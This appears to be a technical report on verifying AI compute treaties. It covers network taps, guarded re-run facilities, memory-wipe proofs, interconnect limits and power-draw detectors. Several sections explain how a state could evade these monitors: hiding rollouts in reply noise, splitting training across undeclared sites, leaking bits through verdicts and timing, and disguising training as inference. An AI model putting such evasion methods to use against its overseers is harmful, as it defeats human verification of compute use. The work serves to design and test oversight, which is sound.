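- **Exact re-runs.** If a re-run reproduces every token exactly, the prover has no leeway. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that this is possible without slower settings if the prover records its exact set-up.
- **Added noise.** The chips would send the scores of about 50 likely tokens to the gateway, which would add enough noise to drown out the rounding differences, pick a token and send it back. This would take microseconds per token.

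Exact re-runs look more promising, since serving software can already produce repeatable outputs. But they wouldn't cover traffic that nobody can recompute, such as temperature readings from the chips. The two sides would have to agree on limits for such messages.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that, with all of these limits in place, a cluster of 100,000 chips might still leak about 100 bits per second, though it calls its figures informed guesses at best. Sending the running example's weights at that rate would take about 2,000 years. But the same rate allows three to six tokens per second, enough for a secret model to answer a few important questions a day. The gateway is therefore much better at stopping a secret model's weights from leaving the cluster than at stopping all of its answers.

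### Taps on the internal network

An external tap would record little of a training run like Meta's. It would capture the code and data going in and perhaps the finished model coming out, but nearly all the traffic during the 78 days in between would stay on cables inside the building. Cankaya therefore also considers taps on two parts of the internal network.

| Taps on | What crosses these cables | What the taps would capture | Estimated share of the data centre's cost |
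|---|---|---|---|
| External links | Prompts, replies, code, data and models | Hashes of everything | about 0.01% or less |
| Links to storage | Training data being read, weight snapshots being loaded or saved | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between groups of chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

The links between groups of chips matter most for detecting training. In a large run, each group usually holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups must combine their gradients over these links at every update. Serving a finished model produces no gradients, so any gradients on these links are direct evidence of training.

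One group of 256 chips can exchange about 205 terabits per second with other groups, far too much to store. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time to the recording device, chosen at random so the prover can't predict it. The device would keep about 0.01% of the traffic. In Meta's model, the gradients for one update would take up 810 GB at two bytes per weight, so the taps would capture about 81 MB from every update and would be very unlikely to miss a secret run of that size. Methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange compressed changes only occasionally, would leave much less traffic to sample.

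To check a sample, the guarded facility would re-run the update and compare the gradients. The prover could label each transfer with its job, layer and training step so that the facility can identify which update to re-run. But the prover can't store all its gradients in case the verifier asks for them, so either it would have to be able to recompute them exactly or the tap would have to store the sampled gradients. A tap that stores gradients instead of hashes needs much stronger protection against theft.

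The main gap is in copper cables, which often connect AI chips within a rack and can't be tapped with an optical splitter. Tapping them would require help from the makers of switches or signal repeaters, and manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. Racks are also getting larger, and Cankaya expects that Nvidia's planned 576-chip rack could train a model at today's frontier without any gradients leaving the rack. Google's groups of more than 9,000 chips pose a similar problem, because their optical links have little light to spare for a splitter.

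Secure enclaves can also prevent a later check of the recorded traffic. If they encrypt the traffic between chips and hide the keys even from the prover, the prover can't decrypt the recording. A treaty that combined enclaves with internal taps would need to provide for access to those keys.

The supply of optical switches is another constraint. Covering the equivalent of 100 million H100s would take about 390,000 switches, but in one forecast, annual production reaches just over 50,000 by 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with external taps, adding storage taps over about a year, and tapping the links between chips last.

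Work on internal taps has not advanced much beyond such estimates. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats as an open question whether splitters leave enough light for reliable transmission at current speeds. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building, with network taps and re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Cankaya has since written that less invasive ways of capturing evidence seem promising.

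A treaty could also limit the speed of the internal links so that chips can serve models but can't train large ones efficiently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and serving differently. Limiting link speed would be simpler than sampling gradients, but it would be of no use to a state that wants to continue training within agreed limits.

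### What the taps reveal, and whom each side must trust

The verifier receives hashes and can note when they arrive, so it can probably tell how much traffic the data centre handles. It might also be able to guess the content behind a hash. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and read every reply. Longer sequences are harder to guess, but if about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try every six-token sequence in under an hour and a half. Each extra token multiplies that time by 1,000. Hashing 100 packets together makes guessing infeasible.

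A corrupt hash processor could also leak information to the verifier one bit at a time by deliberately causing faults that the verifier would notice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if there are more.

The verifier has to trust its own hash processor, even though that processor is in the prover's building, and the prover has to trust its own re-timer. Both have to trust the splitters and isolators, and the people who inspect and guard them. The prover can reach its own chips only through the gateway, so it must also make sure that the gateway doesn't alter its traffic, which it can do by comparing copies from splitters on both sides.

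The verifier's largest assumption is that the building is sealed. A forgotten cable or a smuggled disk would bypass the gateway, so guards and inspectors would have to deal with both. Radio signals from a computer's memory have also carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres in laboratory tests, and Cankaya suggests jamming them.

Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that rewrite headers at that speed, and stock exchanges already use fast network taps to monitor trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Testing whether a hostile state could bypass it would probably take longer.

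## A guarded facility for re-running samples, and the first pilots

Network taps give the verifier hashes, while the prover keeps the data behind them. The verifier learns little until someone tests that data, but the prover will not send weights or customers' messages to a foreign government. Several proposals therefore include a guarded facility, a sealed site that both sides watch. The prover brings in the records the verifier demands, machines inside re-run the computation, and only an agreed answer such as "matches" or "does not match" comes out. Shavit's trusted cluster is one version, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on another to test the data behind their gateway's hashes.

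The facility brings weights, training data, code and kernels together in one building, next to machines that a rival may have built. It is probably the system's most attractive target for spies.

### One check, from demand to answer

Suppose Meta had committed to a snapshot every 1,000 updates and a foreign verifier wanted to check one stretch of the run.

1. **Demand.** A random draw, made after the commitments, selects the stretch from update 640,000 to update 641,000. The verifier already holds the hashes of both snapshots.
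2. **Delivery.** The prover copies the first snapshot, the optimiser's averages, the text for the 1,000 updates, the settings and the kernels onto a new drive. They take up just over 4 TB. Guards from both sides watch the drive go in, and it never comes out.
3. **Check against the commitment.** A small, simple computer hashes the records and compares the result with the verifier's hash.
4. **Re-run.** Chips of the same type as the prover's repeat the 1,000 updates. This takes about 27 hours on 1,000 H100s.
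5. **Comparison and tests.** The small computer hashes the new weights and compares them with the second hash. If the training was deterministic, the prover doesn't need to bring the second snapshot at all. The machines then run the agreed tests, such as a search for banned text.
6. **Answer.** An output device shows one of the agreed answers at a fixed time.
7. **Clean-up.** The machines overwrite their memory and the guards destroy the drive.

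*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also separates the powerful hardware that does the re-running from the much smaller devices that hash, compare and release the answer. Only the small devices have to be secure, and they are simple enough for their owners to examine thoroughly.

The powerful part can't be very small. The weights and averages would fill the memory of 51 H100s, and gradients and intermediate results would need more. Re-running 115 stretches, a tenth of Meta's run, would keep 1,000 chips busy for 128 days, longer than the training took. Taking a snapshot every 100 updates would cut the time for 115 checks to 13 days but require more storage.

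Checking a chatbot's reply takes far less computation, but the verifier must first find the right hashes, since one hash may cover parts of several replies. Cankaya's draft suggests that the prover supply a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file or reply. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the facility's test would show that the data behind a false entry doesn't match its description.

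### An instrument that neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long before AI developers did. Radiation measurements can show that an object is a warhead, but they also reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment between 1996 and 2002. The inspector suspects that an instrument built by the host has a hidden switch that turns the light green, while the host suspects that one built by the inspector stores the measurements. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that avoids electronics during the measurement. The host secretly preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons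 make when they pass through a genuine warhead. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to the same count everywhere and the inspector sees a blank picture. The inspector decides at random which detectors go behind the object and which go behind a reference warhead, so a host that prepared special detectors for a fake would risk exposure. The paper tested the idea only in computer simulations. The nearest equivalent of this test for AI is a zero-knowledge proof. A facility that re-runs training is closer to an information barrier, and its designers have to decide who builds the instrument.

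### Three answers to the question of who builds it

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by an Oxford research group in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that both sides rely on the same machines. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and create a "mutually verified data center" to run the confidential computations, possibly on neutral ground. The report rates rules for data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This rating rests on pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses.

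The facility depends heavily on how well each side can examine its machines. Two governments might be able to check a small guarantee processor, but re-running training requires leading AI chips, which would be harder to check because they are so complex. An H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors. Using a neutral site also has the drawback that the prover's weights would have to leave the prover's territory.

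Cankaya's draft assumes that no state will trust a chip its rival made, even after inspection. Machines from different supply chains therefore repeat the same computation in a room with no outside connection, and the small devices compare the results. Confidential records never leave the monitored site, even encrypted. Suppose China is the prover. A Chinese machine alone could be built to always report a match, and an American machine alone could falsely report a mismatch to incriminate China. If a result counts only when both machines report it, neither side can falsify it alone. When the machines disagree, nobody knows which is at fault, so a third machine from another country would be useful.

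Duplicate machines don't protect the prover's secrets, since the American machine still reads everything. For that, the prover has to rely on the sealed room, the guards and the cables, which both sides can inspect. It can also insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another. Cankaya has since called this version of the draft outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs look likely to become practical sooner than expected and could replace the cumbersome room. FlashProve makes that plausible for verifying the replies a model serves to users, but for verifying training, re-running is still much closer to practical use.

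The third design comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The next day, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) listed research that could test whether the plan is feasible. The plan would first verify that clusters only serve permitted models, and would verify training later (Lui, 2026). In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui warns against relying mainly on the first stage, because an agreement could let some training continue only if that training could be verified.

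In Plan A, taps record what enters and leaves the racks of chips. A replay server samples the incoming traffic and recomputes what should have come out, using programs and weights from an approved list. Only the verifier has to trust this server.

### The dispute over Plan A's replay servers

Within weeks, a critic objected that a server the verifier trusts would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive user information. A strict limit on the server's output would protect the weights, because they are large. It would do much less to protect a training method, which may take only a page to describe, or a confidential prompt.

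One of the plan's authors agreed that this could be a problem, especially in versions less open than the default. Under the default, the two sides would show each other most of this information anyway. The author suggested researching how far designers could limit the server's hidden output, judged from the prover's side. This concedes the objection for rivals that intend to keep their methods secret. The default version of Plan A avoids the problem only if the two governments are willing to be that open.

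The critic also asked how the server would distinguish training from inference, since a prover could disguise one program as the other. The author replied that the server only has to confirm that the program and weights are on the approved list. That is a good answer for finished models, but it doesn't work for new training because the new weights can't be listed beforehand.

Capacity is less of a worry. The critic assumed that the server had 1% of the data centre's computing power and needed ten times as much work per sample, because it would be running programs written for another maker's chips. The server could then repeat one computation in 1,000. A prover that inserted 1,000 false computations would have a 37% chance of going undetected, and with 3,000 the chance would fall to 5%.

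A prover could also build the replay server itself and show the verifier only hashes. Secrets would then be much safer, but the verifier couldn't see which program was running, so it would have to rule out training indirectly, for example by limiting how much data and computation each piece of work may use. That might work for serving, where each piece is small.

| Design | Who trusts the machines | Main risk for the verifier | Main risk for the prover |
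|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually verified data centre | Both sides trust the same ones | A flaw that its examiners missed | The same flaw, at a site outside its control |
| Cankaya's evaluation room | Each side trusts its own | Disagreements that nobody can explain | A leak from the verifier's machine |
| Plan A's replay server | Only the verifier | Work that never crosses a tap | A leak of methods and user data |

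### How much a yes-or-no answer can leak

A corrupt machine in the facility could use its answers as a code, with "matches" for 0 and "does not match" for 1. Each answer would carry at most one bit. In the draft, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At a million separate answers a day, sending out the 6.5 trillion bits of weights in the running example would take almost 18,000 years. But a million bits is 125 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words of English, so a single day's answers could hold a thorough description of how a developer trains its models.

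In practice the machine could convey less information, because every false "does not match" attracts attention. If the two sides accept up to three unexplained failures in a round of 3,200 checks, there are about 5.5 billion ways to place those failures, so their positions can carry log₂(5.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 32 bits. The facility can reduce this further by reporting less.

| What the facility reports | Most it can leak |
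|---|---|
| A separate answer for each of 3,200 checks, with no limit on failures | 3,200 bits |
| The same, with at most three failures | 32 bits |
| Only the number of failures, from none to three | 2 bits |
| One "pass" or "fail" for the whole round | 1 bit |

With one verdict a day, a corrupt machine could send 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes. But a single "fail" doesn't identify the record at fault, so it would trigger the stepwise disclosure that Cankaya's draft proposes for unexplained mismatches. A verifier might provoke failures to obtain more detail, so the prover would want to limit how often this disclosure can start.

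Honest answers can also reveal secrets if the verifier chooses the questions freely. If a learning rate has 1,000 plausible values, ten questions of the form "is it above this number?" are enough to find it. Both sides therefore have to approve the list of tests before the first check. The verifier could also use its choice of records to send commands to a corrupt machine inside the facility, since picking one record out of a million conveys about 20 bits. Selecting records with a jointly generated random number, like those in the gateway's coin-flip protocol, would prevent this.

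The time at which the facility publishes an answer can also carry information. If it can publish at any second within an hour, the timing can convey nearly 12 bits, many times more than the answer itself. The facility should therefore publish at a fixed time, even if it finishes early.

All these amounts are small compared with what might escape through the walls as radio signals, sound or changes in power use. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation can limit such leaks from a data centre to kilobits per second for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At one kilobit per second, leaking the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years. But the same rate allows almost 11 megabytes a day, which is far more than one verdict a day could carry and enough for a lot of source code. So once the answers are brief, effort is better spent on shielding, guards and limiting how long the secret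 records stay in the facility than on shortening the answers further.

### Wiping memory and destroying drives

A corrupt machine could also store secrets until someone removes it from the facility, so the prover will want proof that nothing remains on it after each check. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes one way to get this, called a proof of secure erasure. Amodo took the method from earlier research by Bursuc and colleagues and tested it as a way for a verifier to check a prover's cluster. In a guarded facility, the prover could instead use it to test the verifier's machines.

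1. The tester sends a short random seed. From the seed, the machine computes a long series of numbers, called labels, and fills its memory with them. Each label is a hash that depends on earlier labels: L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ)), where p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions assigned to position n.
2. The tester asks for the labels at random positions and allows one millisecond for each answer.
3. A machine that kept a secret in place of some labels would have to recompute them. In Amodo's set-up that takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor can manage only about 40,900 in a millisecond.

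The formula for sampling records also applies here. Suppose a machine with 130 GiB of memory retains 10 MB of source code. The code occupies 0.007% of the memory, so the tester needs about 42,000 questions for a 95% chance of hitting it. At a millisecond each, the questions take under a minute, though the tester also has to compute the right answers.

Amodo ran tests on a server with H200 chips. It also ran much smaller tests on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, where it wiped over 1.9 GB of 2 GB. From the H200 measurements, it estimated that a tray of GB200s, a newer type of Nvidia hardware, would take 43 minutes to wipe without its disks. Including 15 TB of disks would raise this to more than 24 hours. The test disk was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed down after the first 12 GB and averaged about 160 MB per second. Amodo corrected its first published times because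 the original calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

Some memory has to hold the operating system and drivers during the wipe. Amodo aims to keep this below 1 GiB, which is about 0.1% of the size of the weights in the running example. A thief could take little of the model in that space, but the complete training code would easily fit. The test also can't detect a memory chip that the machine's maker has hidden, because nobody would ask for labels stored there.

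Wiping is therefore better for clearing a machine between checks than for making it safe to remove. A facility can avoid having to wipe slow disks by using only drives the prover brings, which are cheap to destroy. The machines would stay in the facility until the end of their working lives and then be crushed. The prover keeps its original files, so the facility can still repeat a disputed check. Destruction also protects the verifier if it has brought in secret tests that the prover must not copy.

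### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

The pilot Amodo is building on a rack of H200s checks the recorded replies with DiFR, the test by Karvonen and colleagues, so it mainly tests the claim that a cluster served a particular model. Amodo also published notes on verification algorithms for inference and training on 23 June 2026.

Amodo's clearest results so far are for separate parts of a system. Besides the wiping tests, it built a prototype that limits the network speed of individual trays of chips, which MIRI counts as a success. Neither result shows that secret records are safe in a re-run server.

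Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's own status report: the algorithms have made significant progress, but most of the work needed to turn them into a deployed system has not. Amodo grades the security of re-run servers, the reporting of results, the correct installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attempts to break a re-run system had not started. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that the tools are not ready. A treaty that paused training now would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The tools would later allow the data centres to reopen.

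Lucid Computing, a start-up, is trying to fill the gap in hostile testing. Its test site is inside a government-funded research institute in Europe and consists of two servers with eight H100s each, which continue to do the institute's ordinary work. Over 18 months, Lucid plans to test three kinds of claim:

- **Where the chips are.** A separate device on each server starts before the server does, checks its firmware and gives it a fixed identity.
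- **What they are doing.** The operator declares its jobs, and the system compares them with power use and network traffic.
- **Which model is loaded.** Secure enclaves on the processors and AI chips report the model.

The division of labour is probably the most valuable feature. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute's team plans and carries out attacks on it without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The planned attacks include replacing the memory chips that hold firmware, forging enclave reports, falsifying power readings and smuggling data through the network. Before testing, the two parties agree on how to publish the results, and they must publish failures too. This arrangement would give rival governments better evidence than a demonstration by the company that built the equipment.

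Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. That would be a useful cross-check, but too coarse to enforce a limit by itself. For a run the size of Meta's, 10% is 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost four times what the proposed coalition treaty would allow for any training run.

The site is also very small. Its sixteen H100s only just reach that treaty's threshold for registration, and they don't have enough memory to hold both Meta's weights and the optimiser's averages. Lucid says the set-up is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips. The first configuration tests enclaves, power readings and network records rather than a guarded facility. Later in the project, Lucid intends to develop re-running prototypes for the team to attack.

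In the meantime, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a simpler first step. Operators would divide their chips into small groups and limit the traffic between each group and the outside, so that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would cost too much to be worthwhile. Taps and re-running would follow in a later phase. Limiting traffic doesn't require anyone to load secret records into a foreign machine, so it raises fewer security concerns, but it gives the verifier much less evidence about what the chips computed.

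## Detecting hidden training on declared hardware

Re-runs, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can confirm a declared run, but by themselves they would not detect a second, undeclared run on the same chips. A chip can switch quickly between two programs, so a cluster running a chatbot could train a secret model between replies.

A verifier can check that something happened by asking for the records and testing them, but there are no such records to show that nothing else happened. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetry among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. The verifier can instead measure the communication between servers, chip time, memory and electricity that any hidden run would need. Hidden training becomes difficult if even one of these is scarce enough.

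### Slow links between servers

The cheapest measure is to limit the speed of the links between servers. This hinders training more than serving, because serving a model needs far less communication. MIRI measured the difference on two servers with two A100 chips each.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of small language models | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 updates | spikes of 150–200 MB per second |
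| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Answering in text | about 10 KB per second |

MIRI concluded that a limit of 1 MB per second would allow serving but make the training runs it tested impractically slow. Loading a model would need an exception, since the running example's 810 GB of weights would take more than nine days to load at that speed. The verifier could let approved weights through a faster route after checking their hash.

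MIRI's monitor ran on the prover's own machines, which MIRI calls trivially spoofable, so a treaty would need separate devices on the cables. The DiLoCo test also left out heavy compression. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) estimates that developers can compress the exchanged weight changes about a hundredfold. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would cut an exchange at 1 MB per second from 4.4 hours to less than three minutes.

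In an analysis based on about a week of research, Clymer considers a stricter limit of 100 KB per second for each rack of about 100 chips. Google's published traffic suggests that such a rack receives about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per second. Under the 100 KB limit, sending the gradients for one update in Meta's run would take 94 days.

That rules out ordinary training, but perhaps not a DiLoCo-style run with one copy per rack and very infrequent merging. Clymer cites work in which models trained for about 10,000 chip-hours before merging, which is four days on a rack of 100 chips. The changes to all 405 billion weights, compressed a hundredfold, would be 8.1 GB, which a rack could send in less than a day. Nobody has shown that such rare merging and heavy compression work together at that size, but a treaty couldn't rely on the combination failing.

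### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Clymer's main concern is reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into the model's attempts at its tasks, called rollouts. Producing a rollout is inference, the same work the chips do when they serve a user.

Rollouts and weight updates don't have to happen in the same place either. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that used rollouts from machines around the world, whose owners the organisers did not trust. Clymer outlines how a state could divide a forbidden run in a similar way:

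1. Declared servers, with 95% of the state's chips, produce rollouts from a secret model.
2. The servers select the most useful 1% and hide them in the small variations that checks of ordinary replies allow.
3. An undeclared data centre with the other 5% of the chips uses these rollouts to update the weights.
4. The new weights go back to the declared servers in pieces of about 3 GB. At 100 KB per second, each piece takes about eight hours.

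A hidden 5% is plausible, since according to Clymer, intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%. Discarding most of the rollouts may do little harm, because the model learns almost nothing from many of them. However, Clymer cites an experiment in which performance had already begun to suffer when developers kept one rollout in 16, so keeping only one in 100 would probably slow training more than Clymer's estimate allows.

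The claim that a cluster only served finished models is much less informative with reinforcement learning, because the models' outputs, called rollouts, can become training data. Re-running a rollout with the approved weights would reveal a mismatch if a secret model had produced it, but a rollout from an approved model would pass every check even if an undeclared site then trained on it. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that is part of a developer's internal training programme. The chips' records could look the same in both cases. The verifier could establish which models ran, but to rule out a contribution to training it would also have to know who received the outputs and what they did with them.

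### Clymer's three stricter measures

Clymer argues that any one of three measures would probably make this kind of training impractical with current algorithms.

| Measure | What the verifier does | Required strength |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Compares the chip time or memory that the declared work needed with what the cluster has | Accounts for more than 95% |
| Memory wipes | Makes the servers overwrite their memory, then reloads the approved model | Every few minutes |
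| Re-computing outputs | Re-runs a sample of replies and compares the results | Leaves less than 0.01% of traffic for hidden data |

Clymer expected training to slow very little if the only measures were limits on links and the re-running methods available at the time, which left about 1% of traffic open. Developers would need at least a year to get around one of the stricter measures. These are one researcher's judgements, and the one-year estimate assumes that AI systems don't greatly speed up the research. If they did, developers might find training methods that need very little communication, or run thousands of small experiments on separate racks and exchange only the results. This exception is serious because governments may want a slowdown most when AI is improving quickly.

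**Proof of work** means accounting for total chip time. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared requests, measures how long they take, and estimates the time for all of them. Clymer chose a 95% threshold because a prover that could hide only 5% of its declared capacity would gain little beyond what its undeclared chips already provide. That threshold may be enough to slow frontier training, but it wouldn't enforce a low compute limit. On a cluster the size of Meta's, 5% is 819 chips, which at the speed Meta achieved would reach the coalition treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 35 days.

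Even an honest operator might struggle to account for 95% of chip time. Meta's published figures leave about 14% unexplained, and a chatbot has busy and quiet hours. Idle chips would have to be switched off or run work the verifier can check. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timed computing and memory tasks as a way to gauge how heavily chips are in use. A prover could also declare slow software, secretly run a faster version, and use the time saved for training.

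**Re-computing outputs** limits how many rollouts can leave. If a 10,000-token rollout takes up 20 KB and 1% of a rack's 100 KB per second can carry hidden data, one rollout can leave every 20 seconds. At 0.01%, one can leave every 33 minutes. Exact re-runs, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* has since demonstrated, could remove most of the remaining capacity for hidden data.

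In a later edit, Clymer wrote more optimistically that developing the measures on short notice was feasible and that proof of memory and re-computing outputs would probably work. A reader objected that re-computing outputs seems to require giving the model's weights to an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it.

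*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) takes up the idea of a replay server that the prover builds itself, with limits on each piece of work. Serving a model fits such limits because it is compartmentalised, meaning that each piece can be reproduced from fixed weights, a short input and a limited amount of computation. A million-token prompt is about 2 MB, whereas one training update in the paper's running example starts from about 4 TB of weights and optimiser averages, two million times as much. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose. Rollouts from fixed weights would pass, but each new set of weights would be far too large an input.

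Other readers suggested inspecting internal documents, banning new releases, and checking that registered weights take up so much of each chip's memory that there is no room for training. Clymer considered these valid but wanted methods that hardware can enforce without anyone having to trust the existing chips.

### Filling a chip's memory with random data

A verifier can check a chip's memory without trusting the chip. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* gives a simple method, which would work like this on an H100 with 80 GB of memory:

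1. The verifier sends the chip 79.2 GB of random bits, enough to fill 99% of its memory.
2. The chip stores them, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The verifier asks for all the bits back and compares them with its own copy.

Nobody can compress random bits, so a chip that returns all of them must have stored them all. If it had used 40 bits of that space for something else and guessed the missing values, it would be right about once in a trillion attempts. At most 0.8 GB of other data can have survived on the chip.

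Used once, this is a simple proof of secure erasure, like the one for wiping machines in a guarded facility. A proof of memory applies the same idea while the chip is working, with the approved model in part of its memory and random data in the rest. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists a similar check, memory pinging, as an optional addition to network taps.

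Filling 99% of the memory still leaves too much free on a large cluster. On Meta's 16,384 chips, the remaining 1% is 13 TB, over three times what the weights and the optimiser's averages need. Clymer wants each rack to have less than 1 GB free, which is about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 newer chips with 192 GB each.

Amodo calculates that filling a rack's 500 TB of memory and disks over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, so its wiping test uses data that the machine generates from a short seed. The *Notes* also use short seeds, but expand them into questions whose answers depend on the whole memory. Suppose the chip has stored 1011 and the verifier's question expands to 1101. The chip multiplies the two strings position by position, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. The sum is even, so it answers 0; an odd sum would give 1. A chip that had discarded much of its data could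 only guess, and 40 correct guesses in a row are about as unlikely as guessing 40 missing bits.

The deadline for each answer must also be too short for the chip to fetch missing data from a disk. An H100 needs about 27 milliseconds to read all its memory. In twice that time, a disk that delivers 10 GB per second could supply only about half a gigabyte. But calculating the answer takes longer than reading the memory, which gives the disk more time. The *Notes* leave open whether the method would work on a real H100. Amodo's solution is to fill every disk and chip at the same time, so that the prover can't move its secret data to a device the verifier isn't testing. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

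Even with all disks kept outside the racks, the 43 minutes that Amodo estimated it would take to wipe one tray of chips would be far too long to allow a wipe every few minutes. The table shows the trade-off if all trays wipe at once and the prover can upload 100 KB per second between wipes.

| Working time between wipes | Data the prover can upload | Share of total time spent wiping |
|---|---|---|
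| 5 minutes | 30 MB | 90% |
| 1 hour | 360 MB | 42% |
| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 8% |
| 24 hours | 8.6 GB | 3% |

Wiping every eight hours would just prevent the prover from uploading a whole 3 GB piece, but it wouldn't stop the prover from using a model made of smaller pieces. If wipes were a minute apart, only pieces of about 5 MB would fit between them, and Clymer doesn't know of anyone who has split a near-frontier model into pieces that small.

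The *Notes* also question whether such methods are needed, since American and Chinese technicians could jointly set up every chip in a data centre in Greenland. That would be simpler, but it would do little to verify training on the clusters each country already has at home.

### What electricity use can show

A verifier can measure a chip's electricity use from outside, without relying on the chip's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a meter would miss. The main difficulty is that the energy an operation takes depends on the number format and the numbers themselves. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

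Suppose the prover declares 100 operations, for which the verifier has to accept any energy reading up to 219 picojoules. If the prover chooses numbers that make these operations use only 110 picojoules, the remaining 109 can power 214 hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Under both the energy and time limits, and with some uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws, the hidden work could equal up to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. This figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

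This upper bound assumes that everything favours the prover at once. In a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. Re-running the declared work would lower the bound to 34%, but only if the verifier knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power lower it to 5.9%. A meter is still a poor way to count operations, because if that figure also applied to Meta's H100s, about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations could have gone unnoticed over the whole run, more than six times the coalition treaty's limit.

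It is better at recognising the type of work, because training and inference produce different patterns over time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors, which the operator might falsify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power supply instead. Both studies trained a program on examples of training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used only recordings of permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious.

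| Test | Accuracy or detection rate | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy across nine types of chip | Fell to 43% for one unfamiliar disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families | Fell to 48–88% for one disguise; a further test for weight updates restored it to at least 98% |
| Kimpson | Detected at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training | Same result for five kinds of disguise |

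The disguise that worked best in the two earlier studies mixed a small amount of fine-tuning with a lot of inference. Kimpson didn't test it, and none of the disguises Kimpson did test adapted to the detector. Using one H200 and a model with 168 million weights, Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, nearly all of which was idle time. At that rate, separate monitors on 16,384 chips would raise about 45,000 false alarms a day, so the verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

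Kimpson's method also depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted type of work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run and caused no extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that resembles permitted work as closely as possible.

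*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the idea to a whole site, with a detector that tracks the slowly changing rhythm of training updates in the total power draw. The evidence for this detector comes from simulations. It also has to distinguish training from other loads that produce a similar rhythm.

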